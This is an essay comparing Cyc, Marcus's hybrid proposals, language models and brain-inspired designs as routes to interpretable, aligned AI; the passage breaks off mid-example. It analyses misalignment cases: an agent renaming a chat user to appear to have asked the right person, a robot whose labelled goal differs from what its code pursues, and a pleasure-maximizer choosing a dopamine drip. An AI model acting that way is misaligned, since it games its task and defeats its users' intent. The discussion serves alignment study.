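# Common sense, causal models and brain-inspired design as routes to interpretable and aligned AI

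## The argument and its four claims

Most AI research today goes into large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A smaller group of researchers would rather start from everyday common sense, explicit models of cause and effect, or the human brain. They expect the resulting systems to be easier to understand and to keep to human purposes. Jed McCaleb (2026) makes this argument in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work; Astera is a foundation McCaleb co-founded that funds this kind of research.) He writes that nobody can reliably interpret why current models make the decisions they do, which makes their failures hard to predict or prevent. He suggests that the brain's principles might lead to systems "more naturally aligned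 with how humans think and perceive".

A system that thinks as people do may be easier to understand, but it need not share their goals. A swindler, for example, thinks and perceives much as his victim does but has different aims. Much of the disagreement over these proposals comes from confusing similar thinking with similar goals.

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) make the academic version of the case in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. They blame several faults of language models, including confident falsehoods and a superficial grasp of concepts, on the lack of three things that brains have: a close tie between prediction and action, a hierarchy of parts within parts, and a memory for particular episodes. They propose an architecture in which some networks predict what will happen and separate networks choose what to do, and they hypothesize that it would be more robust and use less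 energy.

### The vocabulary

A household robot will serve to illustrate most of the terms. Its owner has told it to tidy the kitchen before guests arrive.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The robot is aligned in this task if it washes the plates and doesn't throw them away. *Common sense* is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that we expect any adult to have and use. The robot needs some to recognize that the birthday cake on the counter isn't clutter. *Interpretability* is how well people can tell from a system's internals what it represents and why it acts as it does. If an interpretable robot throws the cake away, an engineer can trace the decision to its source, such as an internal label for leftovers.

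A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The robot's world model, for example, predicts that tugging the tablecloth will bring down the glasses. A *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes. It determines what a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from scores by trial and error, learns to seek. If the robot gets one point for every object it removes from the table, it scores the same for putting a plate in the bin as for putting it in the cupboard. *Model-based reinforcement learning* is learning to get reward by building a world model and planning with it. After breaking a few glasses, the robot can predict roughly how glass behaves, and it can try out ways of clearing the table in its world model before it moves an arm.

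### Seeing and making

A *causal model* represents which variables influence which, well enough to predict what an intervention would change. Take air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and whether a storm comes:

barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days, that storms follow on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, and that the barometer never errs. Someone who *sees* a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 0.8. Someone who *makes* the reading low, by pushing the needle down with a finger, has learned nothing about the air, and the chance of a storm stays at its average:

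P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The "do" marks an intervention. To compute its effect, one deletes the arrow into the barometer, because the finger now sets the needle, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

A log of past readings, pressures and storms is enough to calculate the 0.8 but not the 0.31, however long the log is, because the same data would also fit a graph in which the barometer drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storms. On that graph, pushing the needle down would bring on bad weather. An agent told to protect a village from storms, with only the correlations to go on, would have no grounds for preferring closing the shutters to gluing the needle at "fair". Proponents see this as the link between causal knowledge and alignment. Rao and colleagues also argue that people learn causal structure by acting on the world, which a system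 trained purely on text has had no chance to do.

### Why language models are called opaque

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that learns from a massive amount of text by predicting the next or a missing word. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that word more likely. Backpropagation calculates each weight's share of the error, working back layer by layer from the output. Developers then fine-tune the model, often on human ratings of its answers. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

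A neural network can be opaque even though its developers can print out every weight. Nobody wrote the weights, and a single weight has no meaning of its own, unlike a line of an ordinary program. Watching the output doesn't settle what goes on inside either. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) points out that two systems with very different internal representations can produce the same behaviour.

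Researchers can explain a finished model, or they can design a model so that its parts are readable from the start. The proposals to replace language models mostly take the second approach. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to build readable parts into language models themselves, for instance by dividing them into explicit modules or tying internal units to human concepts. The opacity of today's models is therefore a reason to want different designs, but it doesn't show that those designs must be brain-inspired or based on causal graphs.

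### Four meanings of "brain-inspired"

Feather and colleagues complain that their field has never agreed on when a model counts as "brain-like". "Brain-inspired" is no better defined, and it covers at least four kinds of copying, which have quite different consequences for safety.

Engineers may copy the brain's *structure*. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as an on-off logic device and showed that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial intelligence back to that idea. Image-recognition networks later borrowed the repeating feature detectors of the visual cortex. Language models descend from the same artificial neuron, and Rao and colleagues liken the models' attention mechanism to human attention. A system can therefore share some of the brain's structure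 and still be completely opaque.

Engineers may copy the brain's *learning rules*. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) explains that a network can keep a standard design but replace backpropagation with a rule by which each neuron adjusts itself using its immediate neighbours' activity. Backpropagation is biologically implausible, according to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), but the precise rule that real synapses follow remains unknown. One candidate is predictive coding, in which each level of the network predicts the activity of the level below and uses the local error to correct its own connections. Rao and colleagues report that under specific assumptions these corrections converge to those of backpropagation. Where that holds, changing the rule would produce much the same weights, which would be no easier to interpret.

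Of the four kinds of copying, copying the brain's *reward signals* bears most directly on a system's goals. Brains score their own states through pain, hunger and, on some accounts, the pleasure of other people's approval. One proposal in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is to recover these scoring rules. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes "social-instinct AGI" from "controlled AGI".

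Finally, engineers may *train a network on brain recordings*, so that its internal activity matches that of a person or an animal looking at the same picture. Mineault and colleagues hope that such training would let AI systems learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar ones. Feather and colleagues propose that the distance between model and animal should be statistically no greater than the distance between one animal and another. According to them, models already reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal figure on common recordings from the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, but the best models fall far below it in the dorsomedial frontal cortex. Even if a model matched the brain perfectly, someone would still have to work out what either of them was doing.

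### The four claims

The case for common sense, causal models and brain-inspired design breaks down into four claims.

The *understanding claim* is that common sense and causal models make a system read instructions correctly and behave sensibly in new situations. Mineault and colleagues say that AI systems should "do what we mean, not what we say". Rao and colleagues support the claim with the example of an avocado. A language model can write that the avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one, so they think it knows softness only as a word used alongside other words. The claim also appears in industry. AMI Labs, the company of the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, wants robots to meet new situations "with more common sense", its chief executive says in DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. The opposing view is that text already contains enough information for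 this kind of understanding. Fellous and colleagues observe that language models seem to have an internal model of the world and of people, but report that not everyone agrees. Testing language models on problems that neither side has picked to suit its own view would decide the question.

The *transparency claim* is that people can read the internals of such systems more easily than those of language models. Even a modest improvement would satisfy it. If a system keeps its world model separate from the networks that choose its actions, an engineer can at least examine its forecast separately from its decision. This is a real advantage, but it can be overstated, because each prediction network in the architecture that Rao and colleagues propose could be a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The engineer would then know which network produces the forecast but would still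 have difficulty reading that network's internals.

According to the *values claim*, such systems would have, or could easily be given, goals acceptable to people. Its best evidence is that humans are generally intelligent and often cooperate. But humans also go to war and favour their own kind, and Mineault and colleagues accept that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. Copying an exemplary person would not be safe either, since the copy would have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues want to copy the capacity for cooperation and leave out known faults. This assumes that the two can be separated in the brain, which nobody has shown. *AGI Program*, an older page from Astera, the foundation McCaleb co-founded, is franker than most advocacy and allows that a brain-like AI could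 prove either "much safer or more dangerous" than the alternatives.

The *feasibility claim* is that such systems can match the capabilities of the leading alternatives. The history is discouraging. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes three decades in which AI moved from efficient, interpretable methods based on expert knowledge to learned models that are neither efficient nor interpretable but perform far better. Biologically realistic designs have often performed worse too. Feather and colleagues note that networks whose units fire in spikes, as real neurons do, often predict behaviour and neural responses less well than ordinary ones. Designers can also copy only what someone has worked out about the brain. Astera's announcement of its neuroscience programme lists what the brain does on about 20 watts of power and adds, "We don't yet understand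 how." Proponents can reply that most research effort and commercial money has gone into one paradigm, so the poor record of the others partly reflects neglect. That reply is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to fund the work than to expect it to succeed.

### How the claims come apart

A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A guide dog has goals its owner finds acceptable, but nobody can read its brain. A loan-scoring formula with five published weights is transparent and may still be unjust. A swindler understands his victim's instructions very well while acting against the victim's interests. Language models set the standard for capability but remain hard to interpret.

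Success on one claim can still make up for some doubt about another. If people could read a system's goals, they could reject a bad system before releasing it, so success on transparency would make up for a good deal of doubt about values. Success on understanding would make up for much less, because a system may understand exactly what its users mean and still pursue something else. Nothing quite makes up for a failure of feasibility, because users will go back to the unreadable system if the readable one can't do the work. The exception is that a less capable system might still serve as a *guardrail* around a more capable one, blocking or penalising actions judged harmful. Outside that role, the argument for changing course needs both feasibility and a real advantage in transparency or values.

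The nine cases bear on the claims unevenly.

| Case | Claims at stake | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a knowledge base written by hand | Understanding, transparency, feasibility | Can readable common sense grow large enough to be useful? |
| Language models | Understanding, feasibility | How much common sense can a system learn from text? |
| Two theorems about agents | Understanding, transparency | Must a capable agent contain a causal model, whatever its design? |
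| LeCun's planner | Understanding, values, feasibility | Does a separate cost function keep a system's goals under human control? |
| Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | Transparency, values, feasibility | Can a system explain the world without having goals in it? |
| Astera's research programme | Transparency, feasibility | Do models drawn from the brain stay open to inspection as they grow? |
| The microprocessor experiment | Transparency | Can the methods of neuroscience explain a device that engineers already understand? |
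| Vision networks trained on brain data and human judgements | Understanding | Does resemblance to people bring sensible behaviour on new images? |
| Byrnes's model of the brain | Values | Where do human values come from, and could engineers copy the source? |

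## Cyc: common sense written down by hand

Cyc is a store of everyday knowledge that people have written out, one statement at a time, in a formal logical language. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but Lenat wanted Cyc to hold the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples. Nobody eats while asleep. You can usually see other people's noses, but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

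Lenat believed that computers couldn't pick up this knowledge by reading, because they would need it before they could read. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are. Lenat planned to write about a million statements by hand. He hoped that from the mid-1990s the program would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

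### Assertions, contexts and the inference engine

A month before he died, Lenat described the finished method in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The staff who write Cyc's statements, or *assertions*, start from ordinary sentences. One example in the paper is about a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns don't. The writer relied on that knowledge, so Cyc needs it too. A staff member records it in the most general form that is still usually true, in this case that animals have heads. Generalizing saves a lot of work. The rule that two groups of living things have no members in common, unless one group falls within the other, replaced about a hundred million rules like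 "no moose is a mouse".

Almost every assertion has exceptions. In total darkness you can't see anyone's nose, and during heart surgery you can see a heart. Cyc therefore files each assertion in one or more *contexts*, each with its own assumptions. The context for everyday life assumes, for example, that there is enough light. Jedi can exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world context without contradiction. When Cyc carries an assertion from one context into another, it attaches any assumptions that the two don't share. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

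Even inside its context, an assertion is usually true only by default. Lenat's team at first assigned each one a numerical certainty, but stopped because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now collects arguments for and against each possible answer and compares them. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc ranks the argument that he speaks Basque higher, because it is based on the more specific group.

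The *inference engine* is the software that draws conclusions from the assertions. One general theorem prover could in principle do all of this, but it would be far too slow, so Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, each fast at one type of problem. One balances chemical equations. Another answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored result instead of working through every place in between. Whichever reasoner can make progress most efficiently takes the next step, until the problem is solved or time runs out. Lenat says in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off about ten years before he wrote, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

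### A short proof

A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Lenat and Marcus use this question to show how Cyc reasons. The engine has the description of the situation and six assertions:

- A1. Parents love their children.
- A2. People are happy to learn of a significant accomplishment by someone they love.
- A3. People smile at whatever makes them happy.
- A4. A person's first step counts as a significant accomplishment.
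- A5. If you see an event, you know who is acting and what they are doing.
- A6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

In Cyc these are formulas. A1, for example, becomes

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that a person x loves y whenever x is y's parent. The engine begins by assuming the opposite of what it hopes to establish, namely that the parent is *not* smiling, and looks for a contradiction. Written out, the argument runs:

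| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The girl is the parent's child. | Situation, A6 |
| 2 | The parent loves the girl. | Step 1, A1 |
| 3 | The girl has accomplished something significant. | Situation, A4 |
| 4 | The parent knows that she has done so. | Situation, step 3, A5 |
| 5 | The parent is happy. | Steps 2 and 4, A2 |
| 6 | The parent is smiling. | Step 5, A3 |
| 7 | The assumption was false, so the answer is yes. | Step 6 |

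The table is an inspectable reasoning trace. At any line, a user can ask "why?" and see the assertions behind it and where each one came from. Cyc can also translate the trace into stilted but readable English.

A trace like this makes mistakes easier to find, and this one has a mistake at step 4. A5 covers only a witness's knowledge of who is acting and what they are doing, not whether the witness knows this is the *first* time. A parent just back from three months at sea might assume that the girl had been walking for weeks. Someone who spots the gap can add an assertion about what parents usually know of their children's progress, and every later argument that needs it can use it. A language model has no line that corresponds to A5, so there is no obvious place to make the repair.

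### What forty years of work produced

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent 100 person-years on about a million assertions. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) put the total at 15 million. In *Cyc* (2025), a highly critical retrospective, Liu counts 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion.

Companies and agencies did use Cyc. According to WIRED, Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems, and a document leaked by Edward Snowden suggests that the US National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats in international communications. The Cleveland Clinic worked with Cyc's commercial partner to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a doctor would type "Find patients with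 bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system would list the patients and its reasons for choosing each one. These uses were respectable but far from the general intelligence that Lenat was after.

Cyc never began to learn the rest of human knowledge for itself. In 1995 Lenat wrote that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". Twenty-eight years later he and Marcus still described a process in which a person checks each assertion before it goes in. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow or shallow, its English too poor, and its reasoning too slow. Lenat's original argument for writing everything by hand is also weaker now, because language models trained on text can resolve many sentences like the one about the police.

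Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that it still shows no evidence of general intelligence, a problem made worse by the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that owns it. The secrecy also makes the verdict less certain, because outsiders can't tell whether Cyc is weak or just untested. But after 40 years the burden of proof lies with Cycorp. Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but even he never managed to use Cyc, as he recounts in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. Cyc is a bad sign for the feasibility of any proposal that requires people to write down most of what a system knows.

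### Marcus's four parts

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) draws a different lesson. He credits Lenat with pursuing the right thing, explicit common sense, but wants to combine it with machine learning. His goal is "robust" AI, which can apply what it knows reliably across a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult can. His main example of AI that falls short is GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Marcus told it that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and hadn't yet picked them up, then asked where they were. GPT-2 answered, "at my mom's house."

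Marcus proposes a system with four parts. One part, the *hybrid architecture*, combines neural networks, which are good at learning, with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. To show why he wants both, he describes a simple neural network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would see the rule "output equals input" and apply it to any number.

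He also wants *large-scale knowledge*, some of it abstract and causal. GPT-2 wrote that if you break a glass bottle of water, "the water will probably roll". Knowing that a bottle holds water in place, and that breaking it removes the support, would rule this out. *Reasoning* combines such knowledge to reach conclusions that nobody stored in advance. Finally, *cognitive models* track the particular people and objects in a situation and how they are related. In the laundry story, the model would record that the clothes were at the cleaner's until someone collected them.

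Marcus's central claim is that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world will "forever resemble GPT-2". The failures he lists show that GPT-2 lacked a reliable model of where the laundry was, but not that a larger network trained on text could never form one. Even if Marcus is right that intelligence requires such models, Cyc would be unnecessary if a network could learn a good enough one for itself.

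### Harm and the understanding of harm

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis connect common sense to safety in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), arguing that a machine can't obey an instruction to do no harm unless it understands what harm is. The instruction sounds complete to us because we fill in what counts as harm. Lenat and Marcus mention a doctor who causes severe pain by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place, but is plainly helping. A robot nurse that equated harm with pain would restrain the doctor. To judge the case correctly, it would have to predict what will happen to the shoulder with and without treatment, which requires a causal model.

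It is hard to dispute that understanding is necessary here, but the swindler's case shows that it isn't sufficient. Marcus accepts the general point in *The Next Decade in AI*, where he calls reliability only one prerequisite of trustworthiness, "among many, including values and good engineering practice".

Lenat and Marcus try to supply the values separately. Their 16 requirements for a trustworthy AI include an explicit set of ethical principles, such as not lying and not causing physical or emotional harm, which everyone the system affects should be able to inspect. They don't expect people to agree on one set, so different contexts would hold different versions, each inheriting from more general ones and revising them. People could read these principles and still not know whether the system will act on them.

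### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus want to combine language models with Cyc because they have complementary strengths. Language models can converse about nearly anything at normal speed, but they sometimes state falsehoods and can't reliably explain how they reached an answer. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject those it can refute. It could also generate, as training text, millions of truisms that people rarely write down. The language model would translate English into Cyc's logical language, which would make adding assertions faster.

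The translation is a weak point for anyone who wants to inspect the result. Lenat's team asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The formula it produced had the date touching the object and left out the person, though it looked nearly correct at first glance. Cyc could build a valid proof from such a premise and still reach the wrong conclusion. Current models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a more plausible mistranslation is harder to spot. Lenat and Marcus want Cyc to repair faulty formulas as automatically as possible, which would help with those that conflict with Cyc's existing knowledge.

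Cyc can also look for causes behind statistical results. In another project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had a database of patients' genetic mutations and diseases that contained many unreliable correlations. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a causal chain that might explain it. One chain led from a mutation to a neighbouring gene, then to a protein, and through about ten more steps to a bone disturbance and early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look up. Checking such a prediction is a better test of the chain than judging whether it sounds plausible, but Lenat and Marcus don't report how often the predictions held.

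The same method reveals less when the answer comes from a language model. Suppose the model recommends the right drug only because the drug's name appeared often in its training data. Cyc might still find an excellent medical argument for the drug. The doctor would then know that the recommendation is defensible but not why the model made it, and so would have no warning that the model may be wrong about the next patient.

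### Can people really read it?

Before Cyc, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked AI researchers for labelling part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then treating the label as evidence of what that part did. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he recommended calling the main loop of such a program "G0034" and seeing whether its author could still convince anyone that it understood something.

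If we replace *loves* with G0034 throughout the proof about the smiling parent, the engine reaches the same conclusion by the same steps, because it only matches symbols. But step 2 now reads "the parent G0034s the girl", so some of the trace's readability came from the English word. If half the staff had used *loves* to mean "is the legal guardian of", the trace would look just as sensible but would sometimes be wrong.

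The danger is greater with goals. A care robot could have an entry labelled GOAL that reads "keep the patient comfortable" while the code that picks its actions chooses whatever finishes soonest. An inspector who read the entry would learn what a programmer typed, but not that the robot's real goal, so far as it has one, is to finish soon. The published ethical principles that Lenat and Marcus want would have the same weakness unless the inspector also checked that the code uses them.

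Defenders of Cyc have a good answer to part of this. A symbol in a large knowledge base is more than a label because it appears in many assertions. If G0034 usually holds between parents and children, makes people happy at one another's successes and makes them grieve at one another's deaths, a patient reader could work out that it stands for love. McDermott asked for this kind of demonstration. An engineer can also follow the code to see whether anything uses the GOAL entry. This is far harder for a goal that training has spread across billions of weights. The answer is weaker for symbols that appear in only a few assertions, and outsiders don't know how many such symbols Cyc has.

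Length is a separate problem. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain can go wrong when each step is only usually true. To see how quickly the doubt grows, suppose that each of a hundred steps relies on a different assertion that holds 99% of the time, and that the exceptions are independent:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An auditor could find every step reasonable and still approve an argument that probably contains a false premise. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer be a good reason to believe it. Because Cyc mostly doesn't use numerical certainties, the trace doesn't show how much doubt has accumulated across the steps.

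A trace also leaves out the arguments that the engine didn't find. Lenat gave up any guarantee of finding every valid conclusion in return for speed and a more expressive language. Cyc stops when its time runs out, so it might miss a decisive objection that it would have found a second later. To judge how likely that is, an auditor would have to understand how Cyc's 1,100 reasoners divide the work, which is much harder than reading the trace.

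Cyc's defenders reply that it only has to be easier to audit than a language model. Lenat and Marcus stress that every step has a documented source, so an auditor can go straight to the disputed premise without rereading the others. They also suggest using a language model to check conclusions, treating one as suspect if nothing like it ever appears in human writing. This reply seems right, but limited. For a question like the Cleveland Clinic's, where a doctor can check each reason against a patient's records, Cyc's traces are a real advantage over an answer without reasons. The traces offer much less protection against an omission, because the auditor has to think of the missing argument unaided.

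In practice, few people outside Cycorp have been able to read Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up Lenat and Marcus's list of requirements but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and suggests that its closed nature may explain its lukewarm reception. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, report that the ambition to build something like Cyc persists, and favour an open framework in which many contributors supply modules of knowledge under shared conventions. Other people could then test the assertions on cases the contributors hadn't thought of, and find out which symbols mean what their names suggest.

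## Language models: common sense learned from text

Lenat had people write Cyc by hand because he thought a computer needs common sense before it can read. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned much the same idea into a test for machines, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which language models passed within ten years. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain how this happened. Several of them had helped create the test, and they think passing it proved much less than they had once expected.

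### A test made of pronouns

Each question comes from a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two. The best-known pair is about packing:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The two sentences have the same grammar, but "it" means the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second. To tell which, a reader apparently has to know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small. Levesque wanted sentences that people would understand at once, ideally without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous.

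Using pairs keeps simple tricks from working. Examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could settle. A sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" is unsuitable, because racing cars and speed appear together so often in text that a program could answer correctly without understanding overtaking. These rules made good pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on *Rebooting AI*, wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour.

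Researchers ran the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun questions, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only what the published examples needed, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

A language model can answer a question that nobody anticipated. It can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and pick the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% in May 2019. That November, a version of the language model RoBERTa that its developers had trained further on similar questions scored 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

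### What passing proved

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the exam was easy to mark but didn't measure common sense. Some of the questions had flaws. Of the 273 in the version that many researchers used, 37 were open to word association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. But this flaw can't account for much of the score. A program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the rest could expect

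(37 + 236/2) / 273 ≈ 57%

which is about where the models stood in 2018 and nowhere near 90%.

A team led by Yanai Elazar also blamed lenient scoring and training text that gave away some of the knowledge the questions were meant to test. When the team corrected for all these problems, scores fell significantly. But the team studied only models trained specifically for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues accept that the criticism doesn't cover later models that did well without such training.

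They also worry more generally about transfer. The same facts about containers apply whether someone is reading about a trophy, loading a van or putting a quart of milk in a bottle. A person who knows these facts can use them in every case, but a model might be able to use them only to interpret pronouns.

The objection to this exam came before machines passed it, so it isn't a case of changing the standard afterward. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever ways to answer this one kind of question without making progress on the general problem of understanding.

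He was right about what a high score would prove, but the models had still learned something. Leora Morgenstern, another of the exam's makers, says in Communications of the ACM that a vast collection of sentences contains the statistical information needed to work out what the pronouns refer to. In her view, this information reflects "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists". The models got this knowledge from text, which is enough to refute the strict version of Lenat's premise.

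### What Davis and Marcus think is missing

Researchers still disagree about how much more common sense a machine can learn from text. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, an essay from the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus identify the missing ability as reasoning about things that take up space and persist through time. When Davis questioned a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Another OpenAI model, o1, could write and run a program to do geometrical calculations but still made elementary mistakes about where things were.

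They don't think a built-in physics simulator, like the ones in video games, would solve the problem. Simulation works well only if the task is prediction, the physical model is accurate, the measurements are available, and a precise answer is useful. A robot deciding whether a half-hidden box will fit in a cupboard doesn't have the measurements, but a person can often tell without them when the box is clearly too big.

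Davis and Marcus admit that newer models had stopped making the particular mistakes they found in GPT-3 in 2020, but argue that new examples keep turning up because developers can fix any one mistake without solving the general problem. They may be right, but a list of one model's mistakes doesn't show that its successors will make similar ones, and their list is now almost two years old.

Their prediction about AI *agents*, systems in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, is easier to check. They expected agents to work badly until someone made major progress on common sense. They cite a test in which agents attempted 175 office tasks and the best, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, completed 24% of them. One agent had to write its answers in a file called answer.docx. Any office worker would infer from the name that the file should be a Word document, but the agent filled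 it with plain text.

Agents have since become much more capable, and they are still built around language models. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* describes how Fable, a more recent Anthropic model, tracked down a stray scroll bar in a web application at the request of the AI researcher Simon Willison. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, reproduced the fault on a test page, and set up a local server to collect measurements. For software, at least, the prediction now looks wrong. It could still be right about the physical world, since finding a scroll bar doesn't require physical knowledge such as what fits in a suitcase. The episode also provides little evidence about causal reasoning, which researchers test separately.

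One failure in the office test may not have been due to a lack of common sense. An agent needed to ask a particular person a question on the company's chat system but couldn't find them, so it gave another user that person's name. Davis and Marcus think the agent failed to grasp the difference between the real world and the software world. But perhaps it represented the difference well enough and was looking for something that would count as having asked the right person. The renaming alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and more common sense would help only if Davis and Marcus are right.

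### Loosemore's nanny

In 2012 Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that no truly intelligent machine would do this. If a person seriously proposed it, most of us would question their sanity. Loosemore finds it hard to believe that a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity yet so confused about what makes people happy.

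Loosemore argues that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous will know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are fuzzy, its probabilities are estimates, and it has to cut searches short when time runs out. If its engineers told it that the drip was a mistake, it could go ahead only by treating its conclusion in favor of the drip as beyond question, while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore calls the assumption that it would do so the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks that a machine built on this doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claims only that it would become "(probably) safer".

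The redesigned machine would work more like a brain. The logic-based machines Loosemore criticizes hold their goals as explicit statements. In the design he prefers, called "swarm relaxation", a great many small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The machine's values would depend on all these constraints together, so one badly worded goal couldn't control its behavior. He points out that people, of whom there are about seven billion, are already systems of this kind.

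Loosemore's design is hard to interpret because its elements needn't stand for anything a person could name, and their combined behaviour is hard to predict from the elements themselves. He therefore proposes giving up transparency in return for better values, the opposite of Cyc's trade-off. Language models also spread what they have learned across many elements, so their behaviour is a fairer test of his idea than Cyc's would be.

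### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, a writer on the dangers of AI, had answered earlier versions of this argument in 2013. He wrote that a genie could understand a wish perfectly, even better than the person making it, and still have no interest in granting what that person meant.

The point is easiest to see in a machine that plans by scoring outcomes. It chooses the plan with the highest total of

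value(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × R(outcome)

where P, the probability of each outcome, comes from its world model and R is its reward function. Suppose that the nanny's R gives 100 points if everyone feels intense pleasure and 60 if everyone is fairly content. The drip would produce intense pleasure with a probability of 0.99, so it is worth 99 points. Better schools and hospitals would produce contentment with a probability of 0.9, so they are worth 54.

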